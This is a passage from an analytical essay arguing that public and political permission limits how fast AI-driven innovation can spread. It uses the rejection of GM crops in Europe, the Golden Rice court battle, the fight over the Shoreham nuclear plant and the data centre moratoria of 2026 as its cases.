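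Distrust of politicians can also make machines attractive. In a 2021 survey of eleven countries by IE University in Spain, 51 percent of European respondents supported giving some seats in their national parliament to an algorithm. Probably few of them had considered how this would work, but the result makes it hard to claim that the public will always insist on human officials.

These studies measure only perceived legitimacy, so they cannot settle whether a machine's decision would be legitimate.

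### Approval in advance

The arguments for human authority do not require a person to work on every case. A parliament can decide once which products are acceptable and let machines check whether each new product qualifies.

Regulators already approve whole classes of products. Since 1972 the FDA has published lists of permitted ingredients, doses and labels for many medicines sold without a prescription. A company whose product matches a list can sell it without a separate application. In 2022 Congress let the agency approve plans for future changes to a medical device, so a manufacturer can make planned software updates without seeking approval again.

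If 500 legislators each spend 20 hours on a law that approves a class of products, the law takes 10,000 hours of human work. That averages 100 hours per product if the law covers 100 products, but six minutes if it covers 100,000. The Baumol effect is weak here because machines can increase the number of products without adding to the legislators' work.

For the kidney medicine, parliament could set the benefit a drug must show and the side effects it may have, then let a machine verify the trial data and issue the approval. In the invented timetable, approval would then take perhaps a few days instead of a year. The whole pipeline would still take about nine years, down from ten, because the trials and adoption would take as long as before.

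Advance approval works best for products that lawmakers can describe beforehand. They could set rules for another blood pressure pill more easily than for a treatment that alters human embryos, because the first application for such a treatment would raise questions nobody had voted on. A very broad law could also leave people with formal authority but little actual control. In Britain, many regulations stay in force unless either house of Parliament objects within 40 days, and the House of Commons last did so in 1979. Members may have been satisfied with the regulations, or they may not have read them. If machines produced thousands of regulations a year, a right to object would give members little control unless they had independent help finding the few that mattered.

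### The time that politics takes

Passing a law can take years. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024, with many of its duties due to apply later. Public deliberation takes time too. In Ireland, 99 citizens met over five weekends, about ten days in total, between November 2016 and April 2017 to consider the country's abortion ban. The referendum that followed their recommendations took place in May 2018.

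AI could shorten the preparation. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that a language model could draft statements of a group's shared position on political questions. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time. A similar system could summarise thousands of public comments overnight. But a consultation stays open for weeks so that people can learn of a proposal, discuss it and decide whether to object, and faster summaries do not give them more time for this.

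Elections come every few years, and voters use them partly to judge how a policy has worked. If elections were more frequent, voters would have less evidence to judge by each time.

Appeals add further delay. Albania's Constitutional Court sent the Diella case to a full hearing in November 2025, according to NOA's *Kushtetuesja çon 'Diellën' në seancë plenare* (2025). It scheduled the hearing for May 2026, ruled in October and published its reasons in November, a year after taking up the case. Machines could decide routine appeals in minutes and leave human judges the cases that set precedents, which are often the ones that delay a new technology. A government can let a policy go ahead during an appeal, as Albania did, but that is risky if the policy would do lasting damage.

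These delays mostly apply once per rule rather than once per product, so they postpone new products without much reducing the rate at which they come out. They would slow innovation more if AI kept producing new kinds of product that no existing rule covered, or if lawmakers had to see how one rule worked before writing the next.

Parliaments can also pass laws much faster when they want to. Britain's Coronavirus Act, more than 300 pages long, became law in March 2020, six days after the government introduced it. Most parties agreed that the emergency was real, and Parliament gave the details little scrutiny. In ordinary times much of the delay comes from disagreement, and people who think a product is dangerous or wrong may go on opposing it however quickly the paperwork is done.

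## Decades of public rejection of genetically modified crops

Europeans have kept genetically modified crops out of nearly all their fields for almost thirty years. Scientists make these crops by inserting genes, often from another species, into a plant's DNA. The technology works, and American farmers adopted it within a few years. In Europe it lacked the acceptance of shoppers, retailers and governments, which better engineering could not provide.

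### Most of the crop in America, almost none in Europe

American farmers began planting genetically modified versions of the main field crops in 1996. Most of these crops are herbicide-tolerant, insect-resistant or both. Farmers can spray weeds without killing a herbicide-tolerant crop, and insect-resistant crops produce their own insecticide using a gene from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt). According to USDA Economic Research Service's *Adoption of Genetically Engineered Crops in the United States*, herbicide-tolerant soybeans covered 17 percent of American soybean land in 1997, 68 percent in 2001 and 96 percent in 2025. Bt corn spread more slowly, from 8 percent of corn land in 1997 to 87 percent in 2025. Seed World's *Adoption Record* (2025) reports that the country had 75.4 million hectares (186 million acres) of modified crops by 2024.

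Farmers gained from growing genetically modified crops. In 2014 Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim combined the results of 147 studies and found that, on average, the crops had raised yields by 22 percent and cut pesticide use by 37 percent, with larger gains in developing countries. In 2016 the US National Academies reported no good evidence that eating modified food carries extra health risks. They also found no sign that the crops had made American yields rise faster than before, so Europe probably gave up less than the adoption figures suggest.

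The European Union (EU) had approved several modified crops by 1998, including a Bt corn called MON810. Then approvals stopped for more than five years. Several governments, including France, Italy and Denmark, declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing modified food. No law imposed this moratorium, which ended in May 2004 when the European Commission allowed imports of a modified sweetcorn.

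The United States, Canada and Argentina had meanwhile complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). In 2006 a WTO panel ruled that Europe's moratorium had caused "undue delay" in breach of trade rules, and that six countries had banned approved crops without an adequate risk assessment. The panel did not decide whether the crops were safe or whether Europe could require approval for them.

The ruling did little to increase planting in Europe. Germany banned MON810 in 2009, and in 2015 the EU let its members ban cultivation for reasons other than safety, such as land use or economic effects. *Biotechnology and Other New Production Technologies Annual* (Guerrero, 2025), a report for the US Department of Agriculture, states that nine members and the Belgian region of Flanders chose not to use this power, but few of them grow the crops. Spain planted almost 70,000 hectares of MON810 in 2025,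 about 95 percent of the EU total, and Portugal planted the rest. Genetically modified crops cover about a thousand times as much land in the United States. MON810 has barely spread within the EU in twenty years. *Portugal Biotechnology Annual 2005* (Ramos, 2005) recorded Portugal's first planting and called Spain the only EU member with a substantial area.

### How shoppers' doubts became a lack of products

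Supermarkets acted on the public's dislike of modified food more decisively than shoppers did. From 1996 two British chains, Sainsbury's and Safeway, sold a cheap, clearly labelled paste made from modified tomatoes, and customers bought it. That same year the British government admitted that "mad cow" disease had probably spread to people through beef, which damaged trust in official assurances about food. In 1998 the scientist Árpád Pusztai said on television that modified potatoes had stunted the growth of rats. The Royal Society later judged his experiment flawed, but by then newspapers were campaigning against "Frankenstein food". Within about a year the large British supermarkets had removed modified ingredients from their own brands, and the tomato paste was no longer sold.

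A supermarket risked little by avoiding modified ingredients, because unmodified ones cost only slightly more. EU law has added to the incentive since 2004 by requiring a label on food with modified ingredients, apart from accidental traces below 0.9 percent. Guerrero reports that most food manufacturers in Spain have eliminated such ingredients to avoid the label, although Spaniards worry more about pesticide residues than about modified food.

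Some shoppers would have bought genetically modified food. In 2004 Charles Noussair, Stéphane Robin and Bernard Ruffieux published an experiment in which French consumers bid real money for food. Thirty-five percent refused modified products at any price, 42 percent would buy them if they were cheap enough, and 23 percent did not care whether food was modified. Driverless taxis could start with the 13 percent of American drivers who trusted them, but modified food could not start with the 65 percent of shoppers who might have bought it, because shops in Europe stopped offering it.

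Many firms then cut back their research. Karine Lheureux and colleagues reported to the European Commission in 2003 that applications for field trials had fallen by about three quarters since 1998, and that 61 percent of the private companies they surveyed had cancelled research projects on genetically modified organisms. The German company BASF waited more than thirteen years for the EU to approve a modified potato for industrial starch, which it did in 2010. BASF gave up on the European market in 2012 and moved its plant biotechnology headquarters to North Carolina. The American company Monsanto began withdrawing its remaining applications to grow new crops in the EU in 2013. Guerrero reports that only three organisations notified Spain of open field trials in the first nine months of 2025, and she expects no new modified crop from Spanish research within five years.

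Stricter approval also favoured large companies and widely grown crops. A 2011 survey for the industry by the consultancy Phillips McDougall put the average cost of bringing a new modified trait to market at 136 million dollars over thirteen years, about a quarter of it spent on meeting regulations. The companies had a reason to emphasise regulatory costs, but even half the total would be hard to recover by selling a minor vegetable.

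European attitudes also affected what Americans grew. Around 2000, McDonald's and the main makers of frozen chips told growers they didn't want modified potatoes, and Monsanto withdrew its Bt potato in 2001. It shelved a herbicide-tolerant wheat in 2004 after American and Canadian farmers warned that foreign buyers might refuse the whole harvest. According to figures in Plantae's *Global Differences in Regulation of Genetically Modified Crops*, soybeans, maize, cotton and canola make up about 99 percent of the world's modified area. People mostly use these crops as feed, fibre, oil or processed ingredients. Acreage understates the effect of public rejection because it doesn't count crops that companies abandoned or never developed.

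### Imported feed and growth elsewhere

Europe has used modified crops throughout the decades of public opposition. It imports around 30 million tonnes of soybeans and soybean meal a year, most of it modified, to feed animals. At about three tonnes per hectare, growing that much takes some ten million hectares, more than a hundred times the area planted with modified crops in the EU. Meat, milk and eggs from animals that ate modified feed need no label, so shoppers have no easy way to avoid them.

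Cost explains much of this arrangement, because Europeans kept the part of the requirement that cost them little. Farmers receive only about 16 cents of each dollar that Americans spend on food, so even a crop that was 10 percent cheaper would cut the bill by less than 2 percent. Feed is more than half the cost of raising a pig or chicken, so excluding modified soy from it would have made European meat noticeably more expensive or driven production abroad.

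Politicians have not openly endorsed the imports, and the approval procedure does not require most voters' representatives to do so. National governments usually fail to reach the required majority for or against an application, and the Commission then approves it. *European Commission Authorizes Another GE Crop for Import* (Castaldi, 2025) describes such an approval for a modified maize in September 2025. The elected Parliament regularly objects, but its resolutions do not bind the Commission. European Parliament (2026) lists earlier resolutions against maize authorisations.

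Modified crops kept spreading outside Europe. The global area planted with them grew from under 2 million hectares in 1996 to a record 216 million in 2025, according to AgriBusiness Global's *AgbioInvestor Updates GM Monitor with 2025 Global GM Crop Data*. China's modified area grew by 79 percent that year after the government, which had largely restricted farmers to modified cotton for two decades, began allowing modified maize and soybeans. Developing countries have planted more than industrialised ones since 2012, according to *Developing Nations Drive Global GM Crop Growth* (2026) by ISAAA, which promotes these crops. The critical French site Inf'OGM, using almost the same totals, points out in *Global GMO acreage remains stagnant* that the crops cover only 4.2 percent of the world's farmland, in a few countries.

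Refusal was easier to sustain because modified crops can be grown on another continent and the harvest shipped, whereas a power station has to stand near its customers. Europe also had conventional maize, a nearly perfect substitute. In growth-model terms, the elasticity of substitution between modified and ordinary maize is very high, so rejecting one of them hardly limits output. The case shows that a rich society can refuse a useful technology for a generation. It is weaker evidence about technologies with no good substitute, and Europeans have accepted one such product of genetic modification, the insulin that modified microorganisms produce for people with diabetes.

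### Golden Rice

Golden Rice is a harder case, because it was meant to save lives. In January 2000 Xudong Ye, Ingo Potrykus, Peter Beyer and colleagues announced a rice with added genes that make its grain produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Ordinary rice plants make beta-carotene, but not in the grain. According to World Health Organization figures in TRT World's *Philippines blocks 'genetically modified rice' production over safety fears*, vitamin A deficiency blinds up to 500,000 children a year, and half of them die within twelve months.

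The first version of golden rice contained only 1.6 micrograms of beta-carotene per gram, so a child could not have eaten enough to meet her vitamin A needs. In 2005 researchers at the company Syngenta reported a second version with up to 23 times as much. The International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines chose one line to breed into local varieties, but by 2014 trials had shown disappointing yields. In 2017 Indian researchers found that the inserted DNA in this line had disrupted one of the rice's own genes, leaving plants stunted and pale. The institute switched to another line, which Philippine regulators approved for food in 2019 and for planting in July 2021.

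Opponents of Golden Rice and a Bt eggplant, led by Greenpeace and Masipag, a network of Philippine farmers and scientists, went to court in October 2022. On 17 April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked the permits for both crops. The judges cited a lack of "full scientific certainty" about the crops' effects, the journalist Jane Bautista reported. The court wanted government agencies to prove that the crops were safe before anyone grew them commercially. In August it dropped a wider part of its order, which it said might have violated the right to due process, but upheld the rest, according to the Inquirer. The government's rice institute, PhilRice, asked the Supreme Court to reverse the decision.

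Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* reported in December 2025 that the ban was still in force while the Supreme Court reviewed it. No new food, and hardly any existing one, could meet a standard of full certainty. The country's science academy, NAST PHL, objected in *766 more national scientists, academicians and top scientists* that the decision "unnecessarily delays its overdue innovations".

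The Philippines accepts some modified crops. Its farmers were growing 741,000 hectares of modified corn in early 2025, more than ten times as much as Spain, and much of it feeds livestock. ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026) reports that regulators approved another modified rice, with extra iron and zinc, in April 2026. Masipag has called for an immediate halt to that rice too. The report also describes a two-day workshop on crop biotechnology that ISAAA ran for members of the judiciary in autumn 2026 with CropLife Philippines, an industry group. Representatives of the Supreme Court and the Court of Appeals attended. Judges need to understand the science, but opponents could reasonably distrust a ruling from a court that had learned it from the industry.

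How much of the delay opponents caused is in dispute.

| Period | What happened | Main cause of the time taken |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | Researchers raised the beta-carotene content | Technical |
| 2005–2014 | Breeders tried a line that yielded poorly | Technical, perhaps worsened by regulation |
| 2014–2021 | Breeders switched lines and regulators reviewed the result | Technical and regulatory |
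| 2021–2024 | PhilRice multiplied seed and farmers began planting | Ordinary introduction of a new variety |
| Since April 2024 | The court stopped commercial planting | Opposition |

The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover argued in 2016 that the rice was late mainly because it did not yet perform well in the field, and they found little support for blaming activists. Protesters had destroyed a Philippine test plot in 2013, but that was one of several trials. Potrykus wrote in *Nature* in 2010 that the rice had been ready in the laboratory by 1999, and he blamed the delay on special rules for genetic engineering. His date is too early, since the 1999 version had far too little beta-carotene. But his argument has some force for the following years, because each engineered line needs its own expensive safety file. Breeders therefore had to commit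 to one line early, and a poor choice set them back years.

Researchers added to the distrust by mishandling consent. In 2008 a team led from Tufts University in the United States fed Golden Rice to Chinese schoolchildren to measure how much vitamin A they absorbed. The team did not properly tell the parents that the rice was genetically modified. The journal that published the favourable results retracted the paper in 2015.

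### What the delay cost

In 2014 the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that India had lost about 1.4 million years of life over a decade because Golden Rice was delayed. They also estimated that for waiting to make sense, the Indian government must have put the political and other costs of approval at 199 million dollars a year. People often mistakenly repeat this figure as the cost of the delay.

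Their starting date matters a great deal, because they treated the rice as available from the early 2000s. The benefit is just as uncertain. Alexander Stein, H. P. S. Sachdev and Matin Qaim estimated in 2006 that vitamin A deficiency cost India 2.3 million healthy years of life annually, and that Golden Rice could prevent between 9 and 59 percent of the loss, depending on how much beta-carotene it contained and how many people ate it. A simple estimate is

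Healthy years lost = yearly burden × share the rice would prevent × years of delay due to opposition

| Share prevented | Two years of delay | Ten years of delay |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 0.4 million | 2.1 million |
| 59% | 2.7 million | 13.6 million |

The largest result is more than thirty times the smallest, even though every cell uses the same burden and assumes that people would have adopted the rice at once. The burden can also shrink without Golden Rice. In the Philippines, vitamin A deficiency among young children fell from about 40 percent in 2003 to about 15 percent in 2008, while the government was handing out vitamin capsules and promoting fortified food. Even so, the smallest result, for a two-year delay and rice that worked only modestly well, is a large loss of 400,000 healthy years.

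Estimates for other crops have similar ranges. In 2017 Wesseler and colleagues calculated that each year's delay in approving an insect-resistant cowpea in Nigeria would cost 33 to 46 million dollars and lead to 100 to 3,000 deaths. For Europe, Emma Kovak, Dan Blaustein-Rejto and Matin Qaim (2022) estimated that growing modified crops at American rates would cut greenhouse gas emissions by 33 million tonnes a year, or 7.5 percent of the emissions from EU farming. Most of that reduction would come from higher European yields making it unnecessary to clear land elsewhere, so the reduction would be smaller if yields rose less than assumed.

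### Why people object

In 2016, Sydney Scott, Yoel Inbar and Paul Rozin asked a sample of Americans whether they opposed genetically modifying plants and animals, and whether it should be prohibited however great the benefits and however small the risks. Sixty-four percent were opposed, and most of those wanted it prohibited regardless. These absolute opponents made up 45 percent of the whole sample, a figure that *Climate solution or corporate co-optation?* cites in its study of gene editing. They were also more easily disgusted than other people, especially by the thought of eating modified food. If nearly half the population really holds this view, evidence of safety will not change their minds.

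Agreeing with a survey statement is a weak test of absolute opposition. Edward Royzman and colleagues argued in 2020 that many apparent absolutists object because they expect harm and do not believe the survey's assurance that the risks are small. The French bidding experiment also found fewer people who refused at any price, even though France has a reputation for hostility to these foods.

Scott and colleagues found widespread absolute opposition in the United States, yet more than 90 percent of the corn and soybeans grown there are genetically modified, and most people eat them. No national law required a label until 2022. Attitudes alone cannot explain why Europe and America responded to these crops so differently. European opponents could act on their views through labels, cautious supermarkets and sympathetic governments, while Americans mostly ate the food without noticing it.

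Many opponents object to the crops on grounds other than safety. *Genetically Engineered Foods and Moral Absolutism* (Jauernig, Uhl and Waldhof, 2023) summarises their arguments that the crops serve the interests of large companies and have not delivered what those companies promised. In Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice*, Masipag argues that corporate seed will replace traditional varieties and trap small farmers in debt, and that malnutrition comes from poverty and low wages. The objection to corporate ownership is weaker for Golden Rice, which public institutes developed and which small farmers may save and replant. But a feeding trial cannot resolve the general complaint about who controls the food supply.

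Teaching and labelling can both reduce opposition. Philip Fernbach and colleagues found in 2019 that the most extreme opponents knew the least about genetics but thought they knew the most. That alone doesn't show that teaching would help, but Jonathon McPhetres and colleagues reported the same year that students became more favourable to the crops after learning about the science for five weeks. Jane Kolodinsky and Jayson Lusk (2018) found that opposition in Vermont fell by 19 percent, relative to the rest of the country, after the state introduced simple mandatory labels. In Europe, a label led shops to remove the product before shoppers could get used to it. The same rule can therefore have opposite effects, depending on whether retailers keep selling the food.

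### Europe's law on gene-edited plants

Gene editing gave the EU a way to relax its rules without reversing its position on older modified crops. Tools such as CRISPR, which Emmanuelle Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna described in 2012, can change a plant's own DNA at a chosen place without leaving behind genes from another species. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the existing law on modified organisms also covered edited plants. The European Commission proposed a separate law in 2023, and its *Council Adopts Regulation on New Genomic Techniques* (2026) describes years of argument over sustainability and patents.

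Parliament gave final approval on 17 June 2026. The regulation entered into force on 16 July, and most of it will apply from 17 July 2028, according to Mondaq's *EU Regulation On Gene-edited Plants Enters Into Force* (2026). The regulation creates a category called NGT-1 for plants whose genetic changes could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding. Once officials have verified that a plant qualifies, breeders can treat it much like any other. Plants with more complex changes, called NGT-2, still need a risk assessment, an authorisation and a label, and member states may ban their cultivation.

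The law relaxes the rules most where opponents had the weakest case, since nobody may be able to tell an edited plant from a natural mutant. It relaxes them hardly at all for the crops that caused the original dispute. The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* reports that, at Parliament's request, no plant engineered to tolerate herbicides or produce an insecticide, the two traits that cover most American fields, can qualify as NGT-1. Organic farmers may not use edited plants from either NGT category.

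The new rules also remove part of the reason retailers withdrew products in the 1990s. Bags of NGT-1 seed will carry a label and a public database will list the varieties, but food made from them needs no special label. A supermarket that wanted to exclude such food would have to trace the seed on its own. That makes a repeat of the 1999 withdrawals less likely. But shoppers who object to the food on principle lose an easy way to avoid it, and they may see the law as a trick if they find out later.

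We don't yet know whether European farmers will plant these crops or whether shoppers will mind. The Brussels Times mentions low-gluten wheat, disease-resistant potatoes and drought-tolerant maize among the candidates from outside the EU, and the first two offer shoppers and growers benefits that herbicide-tolerant soybeans did not. Even if everything goes to schedule, edited plants will come under the easier rules sixteen years after CRISPR was described and ten years after the court ruling, and an AI system that designed them faster would still have had to wait for the same votes.

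## Political permission for nuclear power and data centres

Europeans could refuse to grow modified crops and still import the harvest, but a power station or data centre needs a site. A data centre is a building full of computers that run AI and other online services. The people who live near a proposed site, or the officials who answer to them, can refuse permission. The law requires their permission, and many people also see it as part of governing themselves. How much a refusal slows growth depends largely on whether the project can go somewhere else.

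### The Shoreham plant

In 1966 the Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) announced a nuclear plant at Shoreham, about 60 miles east of Manhattan. It expected to spend about 75 million dollars and finish by 1973. It built the plant between 1973 and 1984, and the cost reached 6 billion dollars. The company's decision to make the reactor larger, slow work, design changes ordered by federal regulators and interest on loans all raised the cost.

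In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) then required an emergency plan for about ten miles around every plant. These plans normally depended on local police, schools and road crews. In February 1983 Suffolk County's legislature decided that no plan would allow a safe evacuation of the area around the Shoreham plant. Long Island is narrow, so people east of the plant would have had to drive towards it to escape. Governor Mario Cuomo backed the county and kept the state out of the planning too.

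LILCO offered to direct the traffic with its own employees, but a state court ruled in 1985 that a private company could not exercise police powers. The NRC allowed only low-power tests. In 1987 it changed its rules to assume that local officials would help in a real emergency, whatever they had said beforehand, and in April 1989 it licensed Shoreham for full power. By then LILCO had agreed to sell the plant to the state for one dollar in return for higher electricity prices. Shoreham never ran commercially, and Long Islanders paid for it through their bills for decades.

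The federal government had overcome the county's refusal, but too late. An idle plant earns nothing while its owner keeps paying interest. At a hypothetical rate of 10 percent a year, a five-year wait adds 61 percent to the cost of a finished plant. The state also controlled LILCO's prices, so it could offer a rescue on its own terms. A local authority that can delay a project until the owner runs out of money may not need the power to forbid it permanently.

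The same tactic failed against Seabrook, a plant in New Hampshire close to the Massachusetts border. Massachusetts refused to help plan the evacuation of its nearby towns, and the delay helped bankrupt the plant's main owner. But New Hampshire's government wanted the plant, which has operated since 1990. In a 1978 referendum decided by about one percentage point, Austrian voters stopped a completed plant at Zwentendorf from opening.

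### Refusal and the cost of nuclear power

Public refusal explains these closures better than it explains the decline of American nuclear power as a whole. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 but only about a dozen from 1975 to 1978, and then none for three decades. Orders had collapsed before the accident at Three Mile Island, mainly because demand for electricity was growing more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis and borrowing had become expensive. The accident made recovery harder and added to the cost of plants already under construction.

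*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) covers 107 American plants and finds that plant costs more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. Costs rose even among plants of the same standard design. For one common design, 72 percent of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings. The think tank IFP cites an estimate that labour costs rose by 18.7 percent a year from 1976 to 1988, while material costs rose by 7.7 percent. At those rates, labour became nearly eight times as expensive over the twelve years, and materials about two and a half times.

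The effects of regulation and poor management are hard to separate because each affected the other. New safety rules forced builders to redo finished work, and constant changes lowered morale. But according to labour interviews from the period that Eash-Gates and colleagues cite, skilled workers were unproductive for 75 percent of their scheduled hours, mainly because of missing tools and materials, crowded work areas and clashing schedules. For the containment building, the airtight shell around the reactor, the researchers attributed about 30 percent of the cost increase from 1976 to 2017 to inspectors and other safety staff interrupting the work, the part most directly due to regulation. Regulation's full share is probably higher because safety also influenced the design changes, but the containment building accounts for only a few percent of a plant's cost.

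Two later projects show that permission alone is not enough. Authorities in Georgia and South Carolina approved and supported new reactors at Vogtle and VC Summer. The owners of VC Summer, in South Carolina, abandoned the new reactors in 2017 after spending 9 billion dollars. Vogtle's reactors started in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the original estimate. Crews at both sites placed concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly than the rates in industry guidelines.

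Germany is a much clearer case of political refusal, because it closed plants that worked. It shut eight of its 17 reactors after the 2011 Fukushima accident and the last three in April 2023. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2022 that the closures after Fukushima cost Germany 3 to 8 billion euros a year, mostly through deaths from pollution by the coal plants that replaced much of the lost power. Germany could import electricity and burn other fuels, so the closures made its power dirtier and more expensive but didn't cause a general shortage.

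China, Japan and South Korea have built reactors faster than the global median since 1990, although outsiders have verified few of their cost figures. These countries have also faced opposition. In 2013 protesters in the Chinese city of Jiangmen stopped a planned uranium processing plant within days. In 2017 South Korea suspended work on two reactors and asked 471 citizens to study whether to finish them. Almost 60 percent voted to finish, and the government accepted the result. The process took only three months, and giving citizens a real chance to refuse may have made the decision easier to accept.

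### Demand for electricity and the nuclear revival

AI companies now want a great deal of electricity, which tests whether demand can reverse earlier refusals. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy 20 years of electricity from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which had closed in 2019 because it was losing money. In summer 2025 regulators cleared Palisades in Michigan to return to service, and that October Google made a deal similar to Microsoft's to reopen Duane Arnold in Iowa. In January 2026 Meta announced agreements with three nuclear companies for up to 6.6 gigawatts by 2035.

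President Trump signed four executive orders on nuclear power in May 2025. They set a goal of quadrupling American capacity by 2050 and required the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months. A month later New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered her state's power authority to develop at least one gigawatt of new nuclear capacity in upstate New York, far from Shoreham. A Gallup poll that year found 61 percent of Americans favoured nuclear energy, up from 44 percent in 2016.

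This is good evidence that officials become more willing to permit nuclear power when electricity is scarce. It is weaker evidence about communities that have never accepted a plant, since the three restarts are at existing sites and at least two of those plants had closed because of low prices rather than local opposition. New reactors also have to overcome construction problems like those at Vogtle.

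Some political refusals of nuclear power have persisted despite strong demand. When Russia cut gas supplies in 2022, Germany kept its last three reactors running for only three and a half extra months. In Japan, regulators judged in 2017 that a reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa met the post-Fukushima safety standards, but it restarted only in January 2026, after the governor and the local assembly agreed. The operator's security failures caused part of that delay. In Taiwan, about three quarters of those who voted in an August 2025 referendum supported reopening a nuclear plant, but the proposal failed because turnout was too low.

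### The Texas pause

Computing and energy, two of the fields on which Karnofsky's argument relies, still need sites, and opposition to data centres now limits AI itself. Texas, the second-largest American data centre market, had welcomed the industry. On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered the state's utility commission and its main grid operator, ERCOT, to stop approving new data centre connections until they had audited the projects. According to WTOP News' *Data center approvals in Texas halted until audits completed* (2026), ERCOT was tracking more than 1,800 projects requesting 474 gigawatts, over five times the grid's record demand. About 90 percent of the new requests came from data centres.

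The pause covered far fewer projects than those figures suggest. It applied to data centres that needed ERCOT's approval to draw at least 75 megawatts, and KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) reported that about 300 might face delays. Projects could continue if they were smaller, generated their own power or were outside ERCOT's grid, as in El Paso, where companies were already building several large data centres.

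Abbott wanted to know about each project's ownership, public subsidies, electricity, water and effects on neighbours. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026) reports that ERCOT postponed a study of how much power it could allocate to the first batch of projects. National Law Review's *Texas Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending a Statewide Audit* notes that the order had no end date and did not explain what a project had to do to pass. Within a week, several operators had committed to the governor's standards, according to Patel's *More Data Center Operators Commit to Abbott's Texas Standards* (2026).

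On 21 September Abbott extended the pause to environmental permits. La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that some construction permits still went through until campaigners noticed in October. The environmental agency then shut down its automated filing system and made companies apply on paper, so that staff would review each application. It resumed normal permitting in November, after Abbott's office told it that ERCOT had finished gathering information on community impacts. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that one permit went to a $24 billion SpaceX project.

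ERCOT was due to report its full findings on 10 December. The reprieve may be brief, because Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who promised to halt approvals until the legislature passes stricter laws. She takes office in January.

### Moratoria and local votes

New York had acted three weeks before Texas, when Governor Hochul imposed a pause of up to a year on data centres of 50 megawatts or more while officials write environmental standards. National Law Review's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026) explains that the pause stops the state's environmental agency from processing most applications that were incomplete on 14 July. It exempts data centres used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care. Maine's governor, Janet Mills, had vetoed a moratorium in April. The Rockefeller Institute (2026) reports that she would have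 signed it if it had exempted a project at a former mill.

| Place | Restriction in 2026 | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | Grid approvals paused from August, environmental permits from September to November | Smaller projects, own power, areas outside the ERCOT grid |
| New York | Permits paused for up to a year from July | Projects under 50 megawatts, complete applications, some uses |
| Monterey Park, California | Permanent ban from June | Neighbouring cities |
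| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Voter approval for large tax-financing districts from April | Projects that need no such district |

Local voters have gone further than most governors. In June, Monterey Park approved its data centre ban by 86 percent to 14, which stopped at least one project that was almost ready to build, according to CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026). *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on 3 November and favoured limits in 40. Only five of the measures that passed were complete bans, and twelve were partial bans. Others set conditions, such as a public hearing, and many capped power demand, typically at 25 megawatts. One Kansas measure places a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can lift it,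 according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026).

The striking result of 40 out of 41 comes from places that do not represent the whole country, because communities usually hold such votes where people already object to a project. In *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*, Slade, Stockton and colleagues count 265,967 votes on local moratoria, 77 percent of them for restrictions. They write for an outlet that campaigns against the industry, and their total is still tiny compared with the national electorate.

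Polls suggest the opposition is nonetheless widespread. In an August survey by the news site Heatmap, 75 percent of respondents opposed data centres in their community. Reuters' *New York becomes the first state to impose a data center moratorium* (2026) describes another poll in which only one American in three approved of how fast companies were building them. In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. That question combined AI with data centres, so some of those voters may care more about AI's effect on their jobs than about a data centre nearby.

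The research group Data Center Watch estimated that, before these votes, opposition had blocked projects worth $18 billion and delayed another $46 billion worth between May 2024 and March 2025. These totals do not show how many of the blocked projects were later built elsewhere.

### Objections that better engineering could answer

AI could resolve some objections, though not all, by designing safer reactors and quieter data centres and by making power cheaper, as optimists argue.

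| Objection | What engineering could offer | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody could evacuate the area | A reactor whose worst accident stays within its site | Whether neighbours believe the safety analysis |
| Nuclear plants cost too much | Faster building and inspection by robots | Interest during legal and political delays |
| Data centres raise electricity bills | On-site power, or more efficient chips | Who pays for the grid, and pollution from gas generators |
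| Data centres use too much water | Air cooling or recycled water | Often higher electricity use |
| The building would spoil the place | Better screening and less noise | A large building that people did not want |
| AI companies have too much power | Very little | Nearly all of the objection |

Engineering could have removed the specific objection at Shoreham. Since 2023, American rules have let developers of small reactors propose smaller emergency zones, which can end at the plant's fence. If regulators approve a zone that small, a county can no longer block the plant by refusing to plan an evacuation. Residents might still object through land-use rules or the courts.

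Safer designs can also cost more. Westinghouse's AP1000, the design at Vogtle, relies on natural air flow to cool the reactor in an emergency. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that this required a steel containment shell five times as thick, which accounted for most of the rise in containment costs after 1987. They calculated that automated construction and better management could cut the 2017 cost of the containment building by 34 percent, leaving it about 30 percent above the 1976 level. General AI should save more than this, because their scenario used equipment available around 2020 and so much of the original cost came from supervision and wasted hours.

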